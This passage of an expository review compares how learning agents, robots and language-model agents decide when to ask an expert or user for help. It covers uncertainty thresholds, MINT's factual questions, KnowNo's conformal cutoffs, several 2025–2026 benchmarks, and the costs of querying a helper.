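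For the main comparison, the researchers set both thresholds to 0.06 because the robots then asked a few questions before the switch, but not too many. A designer can check this before deployment, but the check doesn't show whether the robot will ask enough questions when something changes. For EnsembleDAgger, a threshold change of only 0.06 made the difference between too many questions and too few.

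ConformalDAgger also depends on the expert making corrections that the robot didn't request. If the expert never intervened and the interval started out narrow, the robot would have no evidence that the goal had moved. Asking at random could supply this evidence, and it also did better than asking based on uncertainty in CoinRun, the game with the misplaced coin.

ConformalDAgger also worked on a real robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. When the expert changed from straight strokes to zigzags, ConformalDAgger asked for much more help than it did with an unchanged expert, whereas EnsembleDAgger asked for only slightly more. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot made clearer zigzags.

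### Thresholds that move, and too much advice

The driving study by Abouelazm and colleagues replaces the fixed threshold with a percentile of the agent's recent uncertainty. The simulated car records its epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, and asks for help when either is high compared with its recent values. The designer doesn't need to know the scale of the uncertainty values in advance, and the threshold falls as the car learns.

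A percentile threshold has the opposite weakness to a fixed one. If it is set at the 90th percentile and conditions are stable, the car's uncertainty exceeds it about 10% of the time, whether the car is on familiar streets or constantly lost. The rule identifies the car's most uncertain moments but doesn't measure whether it needs help.

The expert was a rule-based controller that received the exact state of every vehicle, including those hidden from the car's sensors. It gave advice only during training. After that, the car had to drive alone through new junctions without traffic lights. In one version, the expert answered each request with a single action. In others, the car followed the expert for several steps and then had to drive alone for a while before it could ask again. Advice was also available for only a limited share of training.

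| Advice during training | Share of training with advice | Success, traffic at 75% of maximum | Success, maximum traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67% | 55% |
| One step at a time | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| Five steps, then a five-step pause | 25% | 69% | 58% |
| Five steps, then a five-step pause | 50% | 74% | 61% |
| Five steps, then a five-step pause | 75% | 64% | 47% |

Advice on single actions didn't help, probably because the car learns little about crossing a junction from one moment of braking. Too much advice left the car worse off than none, since it had less practice at driving alone. Letting it stop following the expert early, once its own action looked better, raised the 64% to 72%. Each setting had only three training runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 9 percentage points. The drop to 47% in heavy traffic is large compared with that spread, but the gains are less certain.

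### Asking for facts

Asking which action to take settles only one step. If a robot asks a porter which way to go and the porter says "left", it may have to ask again at the next corner. If it learns instead that a door is locked, it can work out many later steps by itself. Fang and colleagues built MINT to ask for facts of this kind.

MINT describes each unknown object by what it affects, how it affects it, and the lowest and highest possible values of the effect. An object can affect reward or movement, for instance by blocking the agent with some probability. At first the agent knows nothing about the object, so the description is "any, any, 0, 1", and each answer narrows it.

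During training, the agent receives the true description as an extra input. The program stores each step twice, once with the full description and once with part of it hidden, keeping the next state and reward the same. Suppose a door is open in half of the training runs, and going through earns a reward of 10 if it is open and 0 if it is locked. The reward is always 10 in examples labelled "open" and always 0 in those labelled "locked". Examples with the label hidden have a mix of both rewards, so the network learns an average of 5 and a variance of 25.

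This variance is aleatoric in the sense used earlier, since more training wouldn't reduce it. MINT measures it with the aleatoric estimate of Clements and colleagues and, by design, leaves out the epistemic part. It therefore treats a missing fact like the door that the caretaker resets before each run.

The measure also includes ordinary chance. A lock that tosses a coin on contact has a variance of 25 even when the description leaves nothing out. MINT prevents useless questions in this case with a later check. Before each question, the agent compares the best actions at the two ends of the remaining range of possibilities and stops asking if they are the same.

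The agent starts considering questions when its perception system has flagged a gap, such as an object it can't identify with confidence, and the standard deviation of the best-looking action's value exceeds a threshold. The paper's pseudocode omits the threshold condition, so the agent starts doing so whenever it detects a new uncertain object.

The agent then builds a tree of possible answers. At each node, it estimates the average value and standard deviation of every action, given what it would know there. It adds branches below the node if

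lead of the best action over the next best ≤ λ × standard deviation of the best action

and the tree has not reached its depth limit. In the experiments, λ was 1 and the limit was 5. The first branches separate what the object affects, the next ones separate the way it does so, and later ones cut the range of values in half.

Suppose the corridor has a known value of 4. The door is better by 1 on average, but that lead has a standard deviation of 5, so the agent adds branches for the door being open or locked. If it is open, the door leads by 6 with no uncertainty. If it is locked, the corridor leads by 4. The best action differs between the branches, so it is worth asking whether the door is open.

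If the corridor's reward is instead 6, the corridor is the best action on average and its standard deviation is zero. Neither the trigger nor the rule for adding branches then leads to a question, although the answer is still worth 2. Both tests use only the uncertainty of the action the agent already prefers, so they can miss an unknown option that might be better. This probably matters less in a maze, because an agent that steps away from an object can come back, so the value of stepping away also depends on what the object is.

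To turn the finished tree into questions, a language model receives it as text and merges branches that lead to the same action. For example, if an object's effect on reward never changes the best move, all the branches about reward become one. The model then writes the yes-or-no question that it judges will reveal most about which action is best, and removes the branches that the answer rules out. This repeats until one action remains or the agent reaches its limit of questions. The value network determines which differences matter, leaving the language model to choose the wording and order of the questions.

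### What MINT's results show

One test used Pacman with an added rectangle whose effect the agent didn't know. The comparison agent asked for the best action whenever its variance was high. DQN and PPO, two standard learning methods, couldn't ask anything.

| Agent | Average return | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 271.3 | None |
| PPO | 325.0 | None |
| Asks for actions | 422.1 | 27.1 |
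| MINT, limited questions | 411.1 | 3.8 |
| MINT, standard | 434.9 | 6.8 |

The standard version of MINT needed a quarter as many requests as the agent that asked for actions, which is a stronger result than its 3% higher return. The difference in return was 12.8 points, which is small compared with the standard deviations of 24.7 and 32.1.

In the MiniGrid mazes, the agent earned 10 for reaching the goal, lost 0.1 per step, and met up to five unknown objects. With five objects, MINT's average reward was 9.69, compared with 5.42 for PPO and 7.81 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that planned the whole route at once. MINT and o3 both reached the goal in about 98% of runs, but o3 usually went around the unknown objects and missed the bonuses that some of them held. With one object, the averages were much closer, at 9.75 for MINT and 9.35 for o3. None of the other methods in the mazes could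 ask questions, so these results show that the missing facts were useful, but not that MINT chose better questions than a simpler method would.

With a single unknown object, the agent's average uncertainty fell from 1.37 to 0.40 after one question and to 0.05 after two. With five objects, four questions reduced it only from 6.50 to 3.88.

In the most realistic test, a simulated drone searched a smoky warehouse for injured people. MINT found a hidden second person in 95% of runs, while language models that couldn't ask did so in 5 to 11%. But Fang and colleagues removed the value network for this test and used a fixed tree with a language model, so the result supports asking for facts but doesn't test value variance.

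MINT can measure the effect of missing knowledge only if its designers foresaw that kind of gap. The four-part description covers objects that change movement or reward within a known range. If the robot's owner has an unstated rule against entering one room, no part of the description is hidden, so the variance stays low. An object that the perception system confidently misidentifies doesn't trigger the process at all. The network's estimates for hidden facts also depend on how often each possibility occurred in training. If nearly all the training doors were open, the variance for an unknown door would be small, even in a building where most doors are locked.

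In the experiments, another language model with full knowledge of the environment answered the questions immediately. A porter might answer "probably" or "it was open this morning", and MINT's yes-or-no tree has no branch for either reply.

### A benchmark without a consistent winner

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for deciding when to ask across 19 tasks, including mazes, video games and moving objects with a simulated robot arm. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, has a novice that does well on the training tasks and an expert that does well on the test tasks. At every step, a third policy decides which of them controls the agent. Before testing, the designer of this policy has access only to the novice and the training tasks.

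Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert collects a reward of 10 over 50 steps, its average is 0.2, so with α = 0.5 each step of help subtracts 0.1. Leaving all 50 steps to the expert then gives a total of about 5. Danesh and colleagues tested several values of α between 0 and 1 and combined the results into one score, so a method had to do well whether the penalty was small or large.

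To choose thresholds without seeing the test tasks, the researchers trained a weak novice on a few training tasks and used the normal novice as its expert. A threshold that worked for this pair should also work for the normal novice and its actual expert, if the weak novice fails about as badly on the training tasks as the normal novice does on the test tasks. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of the normal novice's failure rate on the test tasks. The researchers left out tasks where they couldn't build a suitable weak novice.

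They compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask. Some used the novice's action probabilities, measuring their entropy or the gap between the top two, for example. Others used Deep SVDD, the detector of unusual inputs from the CoinRun experiments. The simplest methods always asked, never asked, or asked at random. No method came first on more than 3 of the 19 tasks, and asking at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods on several tasks.

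Counting first places makes the methods look somewhat less reliable than they are, because close variants of one approach split the wins. But the methods also did much worse than policies trained directly on the test tasks with the expert present. Choosing the thresholds with perfect knowledge of the test tasks closed little of this gap. Replacing the threshold on one number with a more flexible rule helped substantially on 10 tasks. In 15 of the 19 tasks, these more flexible policies did better with the raw observation than with only the novice's internal features or probabilities.

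The benchmark shows that single-number triggers are unreliable in general, but none of its 23 methods used the spread of value estimates, so it doesn't show whether using it would have worked better. The benchmark also used programs as experts, and the penalty for asking for help never changed.

### Language models that ask

An agent built on a language model usually has no explicit value function. It writes a plan or calls a tool, and nothing in it predicts a return. Designers have to use a substitute for value uncertainty, and there are several common ones:

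- Answer probabilities: how likely the model considers each possible answer.
- Agreement among samples: how often the model gives the same answer when it runs several times.
- Stated confidence: a percentage that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- A learned critic: a second model that predicts whether a step or a plan will succeed.

Of these substitutes, a critic comes closest to a value estimate because it predicts success. The others measure uncertainty about the answer, regardless of what depends on it. Samples from one model also come from the same weights, so they can share a mistake as easily as the members of an ensemble can. In the whiteboard experiment, Zhao and colleagues used three samples from one policy in place of an ensemble, and these samples did not respond strongly to the new strokes.

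*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of using answer probabilities to decide when to ask. Someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each letter rather than to each whole sentence, because a sentence's probability depends strongly on its length.

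KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. With a cutoff of 0.2, the robot asks when the probabilities are 0.55 for plastic and 0.35 for metal, but not when they are 0.9 and 0.06.

Conformal prediction sets the cutoff from 400 past scenarios with known correct answers. For a target of 90%, it chooses a cutoff that keeps the correct option on the list in at least 90% of new scenarios of the same kind. A plan with several steps needs a stricter calculation, because each step affects the next. KnowNo scores the whole plan by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. If the probabilities for the correct steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the plan's score is 0.3.

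Ren and colleagues' method reached its target success rates with 10 to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. Its guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks in 40% of tasks and the person is wrong in a tenth of those, the success rate could fall up to 4 percentage points below the guaranteed rate.

KnowNo also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. In its basic version, only one option counts as correct, so a robot facing two identical plastic bowls might ask which to use, although either would do. An extension allows several acceptable answers, but a robot that gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.1 still treats it the same way whether a mistake would leave lunch cold or start a fire.

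### Recent tests of language-model agents

More capable models still have trouble deciding when to ask. In HiL-Bench, the test from the first section, leading models failed most tasks when they had to make that decision themselves.

To study such failures in long tasks, *LHAW* (2026) removes information from clear instructions and gives the agent a tool for asking a simulated user who has the original instructions. It records how often the agent asks, how many questions it asks, and how much its performance improves per question. For example, if asking an average of 1.5 questions raised success from 40% to 55%, the gain would be 10 percentage points per question. The study also varies how much of a drawback the agent believes asking a question to be. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 285 incomplete tasks and that models follow widely different strategies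 on them.

How well an agent handles unclear or missing information also depends on the software around the model. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on versions of 48 computer tasks in which information was ambiguous or missing. It varied both the model and the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. The same change of harness could raise one model's success and lower another's. A designer who tunes a model's habit of asking in one product therefore can't assume that the tuning will carry over to another.

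Training can make questions more useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete software tasks, favouring relevant questions that users could answer. CLARITI matched the performance of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, at 36.8%, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

An agent that decides what to ask based on uncertainty alone can easily overlook the second condition, that the user is likely to know the answer. Suppose knowing the cause of a software fault would be worth 4 points to the agent, but the user has only a 10% chance of knowing it. Asking about the cause is then worth 0.4 points. Knowing which version the user runs may be worth only 1 point, but if the user has a 90% chance of knowing it, asking is worth 0.9 points.

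### What a question costs

In the earlier example with a corridor worth 6, calling the porter raised the robot's average to 7 because the porter was always right. If the porter is wrong with probability e, the average falls to 7 − 5e, so calling is worthwhile only if the porter is right more than 80% of the time, and a badly informed porter doesn't become more useful when the robot is more uncertain.

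Mistaken advice does less lasting damage during training than after deployment. Da Silva's and Abouelazm's agents judge the expert's actions by the same rewards as their own, so they can learn that a piece of advice was bad. A deployed robot that simply obeys cannot correct for bad advice in this way.

Helpers also have limited time. If 40 robots each make two one-minute calls an hour, one porter has 80 minutes of work per hour. False alarms can take up most of that time, even with a good detector. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the robot calls in 90% of dangerous situations and 5% of harmless ones. Then fewer than 2% of its calls are about danger. A porter who has answered 50 pointless calls may not look closely at the next one. Most of the experiments above leave out these limits on a helper's time and attention. Zhao and colleagues, for example, assume the person answers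 every request.

If the porter is busy, the robot also has to wait for an answer. Suppose the call is free and the robot discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Waiting one step reduces the value of asking from 8 to 7.2, and waiting three steps reduces it to 5.8, which is less than the 6 the robot could earn by leaving at once. The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits. Abouelazm and colleagues tested a simple fallback in which the trained car braked to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty was above the 90th percentile of earlier values. The success rate in the lighter traffic rose from 74% to 76%. Braking is reasonable at the edge of a junction but much less so in the middle.

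An answer loses value as the agent makes the decisions that depend on it. In the stairwell example, calling the porter before 100 deliveries was worth 200 points, but after 60 trips down the corridor it would be worth only 80. A programming agent that asks which database to use after writing most of the code also has to redo some of its work. Uncertainty often peaks late, when the consequences of a wrong assumption become visible, as it did for the CoinRun agent at the far wall. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* points out that the main benchmarks for long tasks don't vary the timing of clarification, so they can't measure how much an agent loses by asking late.
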